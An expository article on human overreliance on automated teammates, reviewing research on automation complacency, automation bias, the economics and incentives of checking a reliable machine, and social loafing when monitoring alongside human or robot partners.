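# Overreliance on automated teammates: how it affects human attention, the detection of risks and the outcome of joint missions

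## What is an automated teammate, and what does it mean to rely on one too much?

Overreliance on automation means depending on a machine more than its performance justifies. It does the most harm when a person and a machine share a job and the machine nearly always does its part well, because the person then checks less and doesn't notice when the machine gets something wrong. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have written about this problem in control rooms and cockpits for more than forty years. The problem now extends to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision.

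An automated teammate, in a broad sense, is a machine that carries out part of a shared task towards the same goal as the people it works with. An aircraft's autopilot is one example. On a flight across a stretch of sea, the pilot sets a heading and the autopilot works the controls to hold it, while the pilot monitors the instruments, talks to air traffic control and decides when to turn. The flight is a mission, which here means a bounded task shared between people and machines, with a goal and an outcome that can be judged afterwards.

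Suppose the compass feeding the autopilot drifts by five degrees. The autopilot keeps following the faulty heading, no warning light comes on, and the aircraft moves nearly nine kilometres off course for every hundred it flies. This is a silent failure, a machine error that produces no alarm, failed test or other visible sign. Only the pilot can catch it, by comparing the heading with something independent, such as a satellite position or a coastline.

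### Teammate or tool

Besides a share of the work, stricter definitions of a teammate usually require a shared goal, interdependence and some initiative. Team members are interdependent when each needs the other's work to do their own. They show initiative when they act, or pass on information, before anyone asks. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of 76 empirical articles, includes all three in its definition, which requires the machine to have a degree of self-government, hold its own role and work interdependently with people towards a common objective.

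*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, describes an experiment that illustrates what interdependence involves. Crews of two people and a computer agent controlled a remotely piloted aircraft. The agent could exchange messages with its human partners in restricted English, but it did not anticipate what they would need to know, so they had to request information that a good colleague would have volunteered. This delayed their work on targets. The people then adopted the agent's way of communicating, and coordination broke down across the whole crew.

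On a strict reading, an ordinary autopilot is not a teammate. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in another paper called *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare setting its heading to choosing a floor in a lift, because the function is rigid and the pilot can easily verify it. They expect the same pilot to balk at a dangerous mission on which an autonomous drone replaces a trusted human wingman, because the pilot would have to rely on the drone to understand the threats and to help when it mattered. But they concede that all machines are deterministic, and that the line between automation and autonomy "lies in the eye of the human beholder".

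Researchers still disagree about whether any machine should be called a teammate. The National Academies committee holds that an AI system can belong to a team if it takes on a role and works interdependently with the other members. A person and a dog can make a good team, so "teammate" does not imply that the AI is humanlike or equal in rank, nor does it imply that people give up control. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires people to perceive the AI as a teammate. The paper objects that this requirement comes close to ascribing human characteristics to a computer, and questions whether all the experiments classed as "teaming" meet it. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) argues that people probably cannot feel a sense of teamwork unless they see the AI as pursuing goals and making decisions, and also feel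 like contributing members of the team themselves.

There is also a practical objection to the word "teammate". With a traditional tool, a person starts the action, sets its limits and answers for the result. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026), a study of workers' reactions to AI agents, finds that "tool" no longer describes software that acts unprompted. But it also warns that using "teammate" without caveats obscures who is accountable, since the machine has nothing at stake in the relationship. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) points out that describing AI as a teammate does not establish that the person and the AI will perform well together.

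Overreliance can be studied without settling the dispute over whether a machine counts as a teammate, because a pilot can rely too much on an autopilot either way. The problem requires only a division of work in which the machine does a part and a person remains responsible for noticing when that part goes wrong. The broad sense of "automated teammate" covers this arrangement. Whether the label itself changes how people behave is a separate, empirical question.

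### Reliance, trust and the yardstick

Reliance is acting on a machine's output or leaving a task to it. It is a behaviour that an observer can record, such as a pilot leaving the autopilot on or an engineer merging code the machine wrote. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In this account, a person's beliefs about the machine influence their trust, trust influences their intention to rely on it, and they act on that intention only if circumstances allow.

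A questionnaire about trust does not measure reliance, because people can trust an automated teammate without relying on it, or rely on it despite doubts. A pilot who trusts the autopilot may still fly by hand because engaging it takes too long, and a pilot with doubts may leave it on because there is too much else to do.

Overreliance is relying on a machine more than its performance warrants, and disuse is relying on it less than warranted. Lee and See's example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the equipment's potential benefits.

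Both definitions contain a comparison, and a person's behaviour is only one side of it. Suppose an engineer approves 98 of every 100 changes that a coding agent proposes. If 98 are sound and the engineer rejects the other two, there is no problem. If only 80 are sound, the engineer has approved at least 18 bad changes. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so to call it overreliance one has to know how often the agent was right on that kind of work and under those conditions.

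Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust matches a machine's capability: calibration, resolution and specificity. Trust is well calibrated when it corresponds to what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust above that level, and distrust is trust below it. Resolution is how finely trust follows changes in capability. When it is poor, a machine can get much better or much worse while the user's trust hardly changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the machine as a whole. If an autopilot holds a heading very well but handles another mode badly, a pilot whose trust is unspecific will rely on both equally.

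Specificity is harder with language models. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that a general-purpose system can seem competent at everything, which hides its weaknesses in particular fields. Overreliance is also hard to prove or rule out when the system's answers are only partly right, or when they concern matters such as life choices, which have no agreed standard of correctness.

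Definitions of overreliance differ. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, a common one is adopting a system's output when that output is wrong, or delegating to the system when one should not. When they classified 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents, they instead asked whether people had relied on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. Judging by whether the output was wrong is easy in a laboratory, but it counts every accepted error as overreliance, even one that no reasonable amount of checking would have caught. Judging by whether verification was adequate avoids this problem, but someone must then decide what was adequate, which depends on how often the machine fails and how much harm a failure would do.

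A person can do better with a machine than without it and still rely on it too much. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning system catches 95 of every 100 hazards and that a crew working without it catches 80. If the crew kept looking just as hard with the system on, and the hazards the system missed were no harder to spot than the rest, the crew would catch four of the remaining five, and one would get through. If the crew looked so little that it caught only one of the five, four would get through, which is still fewer than the 20 it would miss without the system.

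The conditional miss rate, the share of the machine's misses that the human also misses, has risen from 20% to 80%. Because the machine misses 5%, the joint miss rate, the share that both miss, has risen from 1% to 4%. The crew has lost most of the protection that a second check could offer, but it is still far safer than it would be alone, when it would miss 20%. A crew can therefore rely too much on a machine and still perform better with it than without it.

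### Looking too little and asking too little

Overreliance takes two forms that are easy to confuse. Automation complacency means monitoring a machine too little, so that people notice its failures late or never. Automation bias means using a machine's advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. A complacent pilot does not look at the compass, while a pilot under automation bias may look closely at the screen but accept what it shows without seeking other information.

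Overreliance can lead to omission errors and commission errors. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it. In the example of the drifting compass, the pilot makes this error by doing nothing when no warning comes, although the satellite position shows the aircraft well off its route. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice although contrary evidence was available. A pilot would make this error by starting a descent that the navigation computer recommends over ground that the chart marks as too high.

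Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish automation bias from complacency by how the machine fails. They studied the first failure after a run of correct performance, and treated wrong advice as the trigger for automation bias and missing advice as a sign of complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, instead attributes both omission and commission errors to automation bias. It concludes that bias and complacency overlap, and that attention plays the central part in both. An omission error alone therefore does not show which of them was at work. Finding out requires a record of where the person was looking and what else they consulted.

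People can also put less effort into a task simply because they are doing it in a team rather than alone. Psychologists call this social loafing and have observed it in human groups. It can happen even when people have no particular faith in their partner's skill.

Three further terms describe the state of the person on watch:

- The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals as time on watch goes on. It does not require a machine that does the work: a lookout facing an empty horizon is subject to it as well.
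- Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow. For the pilot, that is knowing that the aircraft is off its heading, that it is drifting towards closed airspace, and that it will get there in ten minutes.
- A person is out of the loop when they no longer follow a process closely enough to take it over if the machine fails. The National Academies committee links the problems of people in this position to low situation awareness, which has several causes, weak monitoring among them.

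### Where the ideas came from

Much of this goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial process plants. Bainbridge observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the unreliable human operator still leaves that operator the tasks the designer could not automate. In practice, these are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and she argued that automation makes people worse at both.

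Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few well-judged actions, while a novice overshoots and sets it swinging around the target. After long enough as a monitor, the experienced operator may have become a novice again, and must intervene when something is wrong and the job is harder than usual. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over from an automatic system within seconds doesn't have time for this.

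Citing vigilance research from 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Monitoring must therefore be left to alarms, but then it is unclear who will notice when the alarm system breaks down. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for its effects until the trend is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". If a computer has the job because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

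Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and her knowledge of industrial plants, not from an experiment of her own. Her half-hour limit concerns displays on which almost nothing happens, so it does not apply directly to a busy pilot or engineer, for whom competing work is the more likely cause of reduced monitoring. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited her broader argument through case studies in three domains and concluded that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. The National Academies committee cites a later formulation, the "automation conundrum", which holds that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and to be able to step in.

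In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined terms that the field still uses. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which results in monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, which they said is commonly caused by false alarms.

Even a good alarm can lead to disuse when the fault it detects is rare. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds on 1% of the flights where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 flights, it sounds for 99 of the 100 real faults and on 999 healthy flights. About ten alarms in eleven are false, and a crew that has learned this from experience may well ignore a real one. Parasuraman and Riley argued that designers often overlook how rare the fault is when they decide how sensitive to make the alarm.

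They used a fourth term, abuse, for when designers or managers automate a function without properly considering how that affects human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do, which is close to what Bainbridge had described in process plants. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse, so an operator's inattention may stem from a decision someone else made while the system was being designed.

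## Why do people watch a reliable machine less closely?

Before researchers looked for misuse in the laboratory, the evidence for it came mostly from accident reports and pilots' opinions. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) cites a poll in which more than half of the leading airline captains surveyed thought complacency was the main cause of aviation accidents. NASA's incident-reporting system had a code for complacency, described as self-satisfaction that stops people being vigilant because they assume, without good reason, that all is well. But neither the poll nor the code could show whether people monitor a machine less well than they can.

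### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, each participant kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and monitored four temperature and pressure gauges whose pointers sometimes strayed from the middle of the scale. Software handled most of the work on the gauges.

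*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the set-up. The gauges developed 16 faults every ten minutes. When the software caught a fault, a red light came on and the pointer returned to normal within four seconds. When the software missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the stray pointer and press a key. Participants could therefore detect a missed fault only by looking at the gauge itself.

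For one group, the software's reliability stayed the same through four half-hour sessions. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block (87.5%) for some of these participants and nine (56.25%) for the rest. For the other group, the software alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told all participants that the software was not completely reliable, that they had to catch the faults it missed, and that they should focus on the joystick and the fuel.

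The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every block after that. People whose software varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, and averaged about 82%. Detection stayed low among those whose software had constant reliability, averaging about 33%.

Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several other explanations. Both groups had detected faults equally well in practice, when they did all three jobs by hand. They also responded equally fast. The people who monitored better did no worse on the joystick or the fuel, which suggests that the others could have watched the gauges more closely without neglecting their other work. They might have had to try harder, which these scores would not show. For the last 20 minutes, the software stopped catching faults. The people who were used to constant reliability then improved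 but never caught up with the other group.

The researchers favoured an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who had proposed that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that this view is reinforced each time the device behaves in the same way. People are less likely to form a fixed view of a machine whose behaviour keeps changing.

Detection in this experiment depended on whether the software's reliability changed. Among participants whose software had constant reliability, detection was no worse at 87.5% reliability than at 56.25%, which surprised the researchers. The experiment therefore did not show that people watch a machine less the more reliable it is, although the result is often taken to mean that. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) provided better evidence on the level of reliability. They studied machines that failed much less often and found that people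 monitored worse as reliability rose.

In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch. They caught nearly everything, whether the software's reliability was constant or variable. In these sessions, constant reliability therefore led to complacency only when people also had other tasks to do.

### One failure, late in the watch

Software that caught 87.5% of faults still missed two every ten minutes, far more often than an autopilot fails. A pilot may go months without seeing a serious failure and then face one without warning.

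In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman tested how well people monitored automation that failed only once in a half-hour session. Some participants did all three flight tasks, some only watched the gauges, and some did a simple watchkeeping task. In both the three-task group and the watchkeeping group, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. Those who only watched the gauges did equally well in both periods.

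Monitoring can therefore get worse even when people aren't doing several tasks at once. The decline on the simple task looks like an ordinary vigilance decrement, which affects people who have too little to do. Four moving gauges may have been interesting enough to hold people's attention for half an hour when they had no other task. Each person met only one failure, so the experiment could record only whether they noticed it. This measure is coarse, but the experiment is much closer to the problem that real operators face.

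### Where people look, and what they take in

A person can miss a stray pointer because they never looked at it, or because they looked but did not notice it. Detection rates do not show which of these happened, so researchers began to record where people looked.

Some people do look less often. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave air traffic controllers an aid that pointed out aircraft on conflicting paths, then made it miss one conflict. The controllers who also missed that conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) cites evidence that drivers who trust the automation more watch the road less, and a 2013 study in which people paid less attention to the road with several automated systems running than with simpler ones. In most earlier work on attention and trust, though, the drivers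 also had another task, such as one on a screen, so it is hard to tell how much they looked away because they trusted the car and how much because the other task drew their attention.

Looking at the right place does not guarantee detection either. In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found that people still monitored the gauges poorly at the centre of the screen if the software's reliability was constant. This suggests that the gauges' distance from the joystick task was not the only reason for poor monitoring in the original experiment.

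Experienced professionals also look without taking in what they see. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the indicators that showed the automation's mode. They often failed to notice when the mode changed by itself, and at other times they looked at the indicator but did not work out what the new mode would make the aircraft do. Poor displays and the pilots' incomplete understanding of the modes were part of the problem, so better attention alone would not have solved it.

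Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that participants followed an automated aid's wrong diagnosis for different reasons. The participants ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults, and after a run of correct diagnoses the aid gave a wrong one. The researchers logged which readings each person opened before acting. Some people followed the wrong diagnosis without opening all the readings that would have shown it was wrong. Others opened the readings but discounted what they saw, or apparently did not take it in.

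A count of glances or clicks gives an upper limit on how much a person checked, because a person has to look at a gauge to check it but can look at it without checking it.

### The attentional model

Parasuraman and Manzey pulled much of the earlier evidence together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which contains the field's best-known account of how monitoring declines. It works roughly as follows:

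1. The machine, the person and the situation together make someone more or less prone to complacency. It matters how reliable and how consistent the machine is, how the person feels about technology, how tired they are and how much else they have to do.
2. When other tasks compete for attention, a person who is prone to complacency gives less of it to the automated task. They sample the underlying information less often, or sample it and process it less thoroughly.
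3. Their situation awareness gets worse. As long as the machine works, this has no visible effect.
4. Since nothing has gone wrong, the person learns that less checking is good enough, and becomes more prone to complacency than before.
5. When the machine does fail, the lack of attention can lead to an omission or commission error. If the person then finds out about the error, they become more suspicious and start checking again.

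Steps 4 and 5 have opposite effects on how much a person checks the machine, but they don't happen equally often. The machine works nearly all the time, so the person is constantly learning to check less and only occasionally learning to check more. Silent failures make this worse, because an undiscovered error feels just like success and reinforces the lax checking that missed it.

The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Under the model, this may be because more practice with a machine that works means more time in step 4. The review also found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it.

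Later work has supported parts of this model and complicated others. Two of the routes to error that Manzey and his colleagues found in 2012, checking incompletely and looking at information without taking it in, are failures of attention and fit the model well. The people who saw the contrary readings and discounted them fit less well, because they had the evidence but weighed it badly, or perhaps reasonably, given how often the aid had been right. The condition that people must have competing tasks is also too narrow if it is meant to cover all poor monitoring, since people in the single-failure experiment got worse at a simple task with nothing to distract them.

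The model was intended as a heuristic framework for research and does not predict how much monitoring will fall in a given job. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* still used it in 2023 to describe how complacency changes as a person gains experience with a machine, but noted that researchers had not agreed on an exact definition of complacency.

### What a check is worth

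The model also leaves out whether checking is worth the time and effort it takes. Most checks of a reliable machine find nothing.

Let p be the chance that the machine has failed on a given task, d the chance that a check catches the failure, L the loss if the failure gets through, and c the cost of the check, in the same units as L. A check saves p × d × L on average, so it pays when

p × d × L > c

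Suppose a check costs $1, an uncaught failure costs $500, and a check catches 80% of failures. Checking is worthwhile only if the machine fails on more than 1 / (0.8 × 500) of its tasks, which is 0.25%, or one in 400. If it fails once in 1,000 tasks, checking all 1,000 costs $1,000 and saves only $400 on average. A person who doesn't check that machine is making the right decision, even though a failure will eventually get through.

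The calculation changes for a worker who bears only part of the loss. If they bear a tenth of it, they lose 50 from each uncaught failure, and checking is worth their effort only if p is above 2.5%. When p is between 0.25% and 2.5%, the check is worth making for the organisation but not for the worker. At a failure rate of 1%, for instance, a worker who skips 1,000 checks saves 1,000 in effort and lets through eight failures that they would have caught. Those failures cause a total loss of 4,000, of which the worker bears 400.

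This worker may know exactly how often the machine fails, and needn't be tired, bored or overtrusting. But in practice the psychological and economic explanations are hard to separate, because the quantities in the formula depend on what the person is doing and has experienced.

How much a person loses by checking a machine depends on what else they have to do. A participant who only had to watch the gauges lost almost nothing by looking at them, while one who also had to track a target with a joystick had to look away from it for every check. So the formula gives a second explanation for why people monitored well when they had no other task.

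The chance of catching a failure, d, falls if the person is tired or has lost the skill to tell a good result from a bad one. If d drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the organisation's threshold rises from 0.25% to 1%. Someone who has begun to check carelessly therefore has less reason to check at all, because each check is less likely to catch a failure.

People also have to estimate p, usually from their own experience. If a machine fails on 1% of tasks, someone who checks 100 tasks perfectly still has a 37% chance of finding no failures. Someone who has mostly stopped checking learns even less. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which supervisors may never find out whether the machine is better than they are, because of how they verify its work and how little they explore alternatives.

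The result depends heavily on the loss, L. If L is 1,000,000 instead of 500, a check that costs 1 is worth making even if the machine fails only once in 800,000 tasks. A crew should therefore monitor an autopilot even if it hardly ever fails. A spelling mistake usually causes a much smaller loss, so a clerk may be right not to monitor a spelling checker that goes wrong every day.

### Paying for attention

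An employer could try to align the worker's interest with its own by paying for correct results. Bastani and Cachon (2025) modelled this approach and found that it gets more expensive as the AI improves, which they called the human–AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalised the result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

A worker receives an answer from an AI, and the answer is wrong with probability p. The worker chooses how much effort e, between 0 and 1, to put into checking it. Effort costs the worker c(e) and gives them a chance q(e) of catching and correcting a mistake if there is one. The final answer is therefore right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). The employer can find out whether it is right, but cannot see the worker's effort. A worker who makes no effort and catches nothing is still right with probability 1 − p, so when the AI is very good, an idle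 worker's results look almost the same as a careful one's.

Now suppose the employer pays R for each right answer. Extra effort earns the worker something only when the AI was wrong, so the expected gain from a little more effort is R × p × q′(e), where q′(e) is the rate at which effort improves detection. The worker stops adding effort when this gain equals the extra cost of the effort, c′(e). To get a particular level of effort, the employer therefore has to pay

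R = c′(e) / (p × q′(e))

The less often the AI errs, the more an employer must pay to have the same share of its errors caught. Suppose a worker who puts in effort e catches a share q(e) = e of the errors, and that this effort costs the worker c(e) = e²/2. If the AI errs at rate p and the employer pays R for each right answer, the worker chooses e = R × p. An employer who wants 80% of the errors caught must therefore pay 0.8/p for each right answer. That is 8 if the AI errs on one task in ten, 80 if it errs on one in 100, and 800 if it errs on one in 1,000. The effort costs the worker 0.32 in every case, and most of the extra money pays for answers that would have been right anyway.

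Suppose again that an uncaught error costs the employer 500. If the AI errs on one task in 100, a worker who catches 80% of its errors saves the employer 4 per task, and the effort costs the worker 0.32. But an employer who pays only by results would have to spend about 80 per task to get the worker to check. A sensible employer would not pay for checking, although both sides could gain from it if the employer could see the worker's effort.

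How steeply pay must rise depends on the payment scheme. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay is a linear function of correct answers and the worker is indifferent to risk, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. This result also covers random spot checks. For more elaborate schemes that still depend only on correctness, they prove that pay must grow without limit as p approaches zero, but the minimum they establish for a worker who is indifferent to risk rises only with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from one in ten to one in 1,000, 1/p grows a hundredfold while its logarithm triples.

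The result depends heavily on three of the model's assumptions. First, pay can never be negative. If the employer could fine the worker heavily for each error that got through, it could reward care without paying large sums for the AI's correct answers. But few workers could afford the fine or would accept the job. Second, the worker cares only about money and effort. The model therefore leaves out motives like those of a nurse who checks a dose because a patient could die, and such motives are presumably why much checking happens. Third, pay depends on whether ordinary answers are correct, so the result does not apply to rewards for catching deliberately planted errors.

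Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary for managers of Bastani and Cachon's work, says that firms in this position might rationally limit or delay their use of the better AI, rely on it completely and accept the occasional failure, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. It also suggests that an AI that is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others is better than one that is equally reliable at everything. Workers can then skip checking tasks where p in the checking formula is close to zero and concentrate on those where it is high.

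The economists Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider a firm that can let either a person or an AI make a decision. The AI's choices may match the firm's interests more closely, but the firm also needs the person to put effort into learning about the options. People have less reason to do so if the AI is likely to decide anyway. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* gives the example of a human resources manager who puts less effort into finding outstanding candidates.

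In a field experiment described in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review nearly 8,000 résumés with the help of AI systems of different quality. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés and judged them less accurately than those with the worse one. The study was preregistered, meaning Dell'Acqua committed to the design in advance, and the recruiters were doing work they knew. But it covers only one occupation, and the result would not hold for an AI so good that a recruiter could add nothing to it.

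### Is it really complacency?

If skipping a check can be the right decision, a missed failure does not prove that anyone was complacent. Moray and Inagaki made this objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). A person watching several displays cannot look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some events. To show that a person was complacent, one has to establish how often they should have looked and that they looked less often.

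In the 1992 set-up, each fault that the software missed was visible for ten seconds. To be sure of catching them all, a participant would have had to look at the gauges at least every ten seconds, or about 60 times in a ten-minute block. When the software was at its more reliable level, those 60 looks would have found two faults. The experimenters had also told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel. A participant who followed this instruction and looked at the gauges every 30 seconds would have caught about a third of the faults, roughly the same share as the people who had software of constant reliability actually caught.

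One reply to Moray and Inagaki is that the people with variable software caught far more of the faults it missed than the people with constant software did, and did no worse at the other tasks. Both groups had the same instructions, and the software missed equally many faults on average, so it was possible to catch more than the constant-software group did. But this doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki, because the experiment didn't define how serious a missed fault was compared with poor joystick control, and without that there is no correct rate of looking.

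Dekker and Hollnagel's *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) questions whether complacency explains anything. An investigator may say that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency, but often the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning. The word then renames the event without identifying a cause. The explanation is also very hard to refute, because investigators apply it after they know the outcome. If two pilots monitor in the same way and only one has an autopilot that fails, only that pilot will be called complacent.

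Defenders of the concept accept that people often use it this way, and have tried to define it more tightly. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* takes a working definition from Parasuraman and Manzey that has three conditions. A person must be monitoring an automated system, the monitoring must be less frequent than some standard requires, and performance must visibly suffer as a result. The second condition keeps the definition from being circular, because an observer can measure how often someone looks before anything has gone wrong.

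Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured how thoroughly people checked an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. They worked out in advance which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis, then compared these with the readings participants opened. On average, participants opened fewer than they needed, including when the diagnosis was correct and no harm followed. Because the standard was set in advance, the finding doesn't depend on hindsight. Moray and Inagaki's objection still applies, however, because complete verification may not be worth the effort.

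Qi and Wang's model helps distinguish a sensible reduction in effort from a mistaken one. In the model, a worker divides limited capacity between doing each project carefully and completing more projects. If the worker knows how good the AI is, then as it improves they spend less effort on each project and finish more of them, and total performance rises. This reduction in effort is what makes the better AI useful, though an observer who saw only the falling effort might call it complacency. If the worker overestimates the AI, they cut their effort too far, and over a certain range a better AI makes total performance worse. A worker who underestimates the AI still benefits from improvements, but more slowly.

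Whether a worker is right to put in less effort therefore depends on how accurate their beliefs about the AI are. In Qi and Wang's model, though, even a well-informed worker may spread their effort over more projects than the firm would like, because the firm pays to run the AI on each one.

When failures are rare, people often cannot tell which of these cases applies. If a machine fails once in 10,000 tasks, someone would have to check about 100,000 results to see ten failures, and the estimated failure rate would still be rough. Few organisations check that many before deciding how closely their staff should watch, so they may have no reliable way to judge whether anyone is watching too little.

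## Does it matter whether the machine is a teammate or a tool?

If social loafing also happens with machine partners, people might check a machine less when it is presented as a teammate than when it is presented as a tool. But people also check a machine less when it is reliable, for reasons unrelated to teamwork. Most experiments on human–machine teams mix these two influences, so separating their effects takes some care.

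### Social loafing between people

Research on social loafing began in the nineteenth century, when the French engineer Max Ringelmann noticed that people pull a rope less hard in a group than they do alone. They might simply have been pulling at slightly different moments, so later experimenters had people pull alone while believing they were in a group. According to FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, a teaching resource on psychological research, these people used significantly less force than those who knew they were alone. They had no group to coordinate with, so the loss had to come from motivation.

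In a 1993 review of research on loafing, Karau and Williams found that people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, when their own work duplicates someone else's, and when they see little value in the task. A second check on a reliable machine often meets most of these conditions. The machine has already done the same inspection, it is rarely wrong, and if the final result is correct, nobody can tell whether the person looked properly.

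Duplicated work doesn't always make people careless, though. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997) describes an error-checking experiment in which a redundant system could strengthen or blur accountability, depending on the system's status. Greater accountability could make people more accurate and make them spend longer on the task.

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin have studied what happens when two people monitor the same automation. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) divided 46 people into three groups and told some of them that a second person was monitoring too. Those people cross-checked the automation less and missed more of its failures. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey found a similar result with 36 people in a simulated chemical control room. People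 who thought a crewmate was also monitoring checked so much less that the pair's combined checks did not exceed those of one person working alone.

Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, put a figure on the loss. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer automation failures than people who worked alone, and even the two partners' combined performance was no better than one person's. (The loss disappeared when people expected feedback on their individual performance.)

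If each member of a pair finds a quarter fewer failures, the loss can cancel out the benefit of having a second person. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person working alone finds 90% of failures. Two such people should find 99% between them, provided that they miss things independently. If each finds a quarter fewer, or 67.5%, the pair finds about 89%, slightly less than one person working alone.

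The conditions in these experiments differed in whether people believed that someone else was also monitoring the automation. That belief reduced their checking, beyond any effect of the automation's reliability. But the partner was always human, so the experiments don't show that people loaf in the same way when their partner is a machine.

In *Sequential Human Redundancy*, Cymek and Manzey (2022) had two people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. The first checker made almost no mistakes, and the second could see how well the first had done. As second checkers learned that their partners were reliable, they checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone.

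This gradual decline closely resembles automation complacency, except that no one was relying on automation. People seem to learn to check less when their partner is nearly always right, whether that partner is a person or a machine. A similar decline in a human–machine team would therefore not show that people were responding to the machine as a teammate.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

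In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) put a robot in the role of first inspector. They recruited 44 students and analysed results from 42, aged 22 to 30. Everyone searched the same 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults, in four blocks of 80, each containing 24 defects.

Each image started out blurred, and participants moved a small square over it with the mouse to bring one patch at a time into focus. This let the researchers record how much of each board a person uncovered and how long they spent on it.

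One group inspected the boards alone. The other group received boards that an industrial robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected first, with a red mark around each defect it had found. The researchers told this group to look for defects the robot had missed and to remove any wrong marks. Panda had not actually inspected anything, but participants in both groups had watched it move a webcam over trays of boards, which made the story believable. Panda also kept working while the first group inspected alone, supposedly on a different set of boards, so the robot's presence alone cannot explain a difference between the groups.

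In the first three blocks, the robot's red marks covered every defect. In the last block they left out five of the 24, which gave the robot an overall detection rate of 94.8%. People working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average. People working alone found 4.2, or about 85%. This was close to the 80% of defects they found over the whole experiment, so the five were not unusually hard to spot.

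None of the measures of effort showed this difference. Both groups uncovered between 87.5% and 92% of the area of the boards. Both sped up, from about 19 seconds per image in the first block to about 11 seconds in the last two. In the questionnaire afterwards, both said they had tried hard, felt responsible for the task and done a good job.

The people working after the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards, but Cymek and colleagues concluded that they had probably paid less attention to what it uncovered. Airline pilots have similarly looked at a mode indicator without working out what the new mode would do. If this is right, a supervisor who measured how long inspectors spent on each board, or how much of it they covered, would not notice the problem. The researchers inferred the loss of attention from the missed defects rather than measuring it, and suggested that future studies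 might detect it by recording brain activity.

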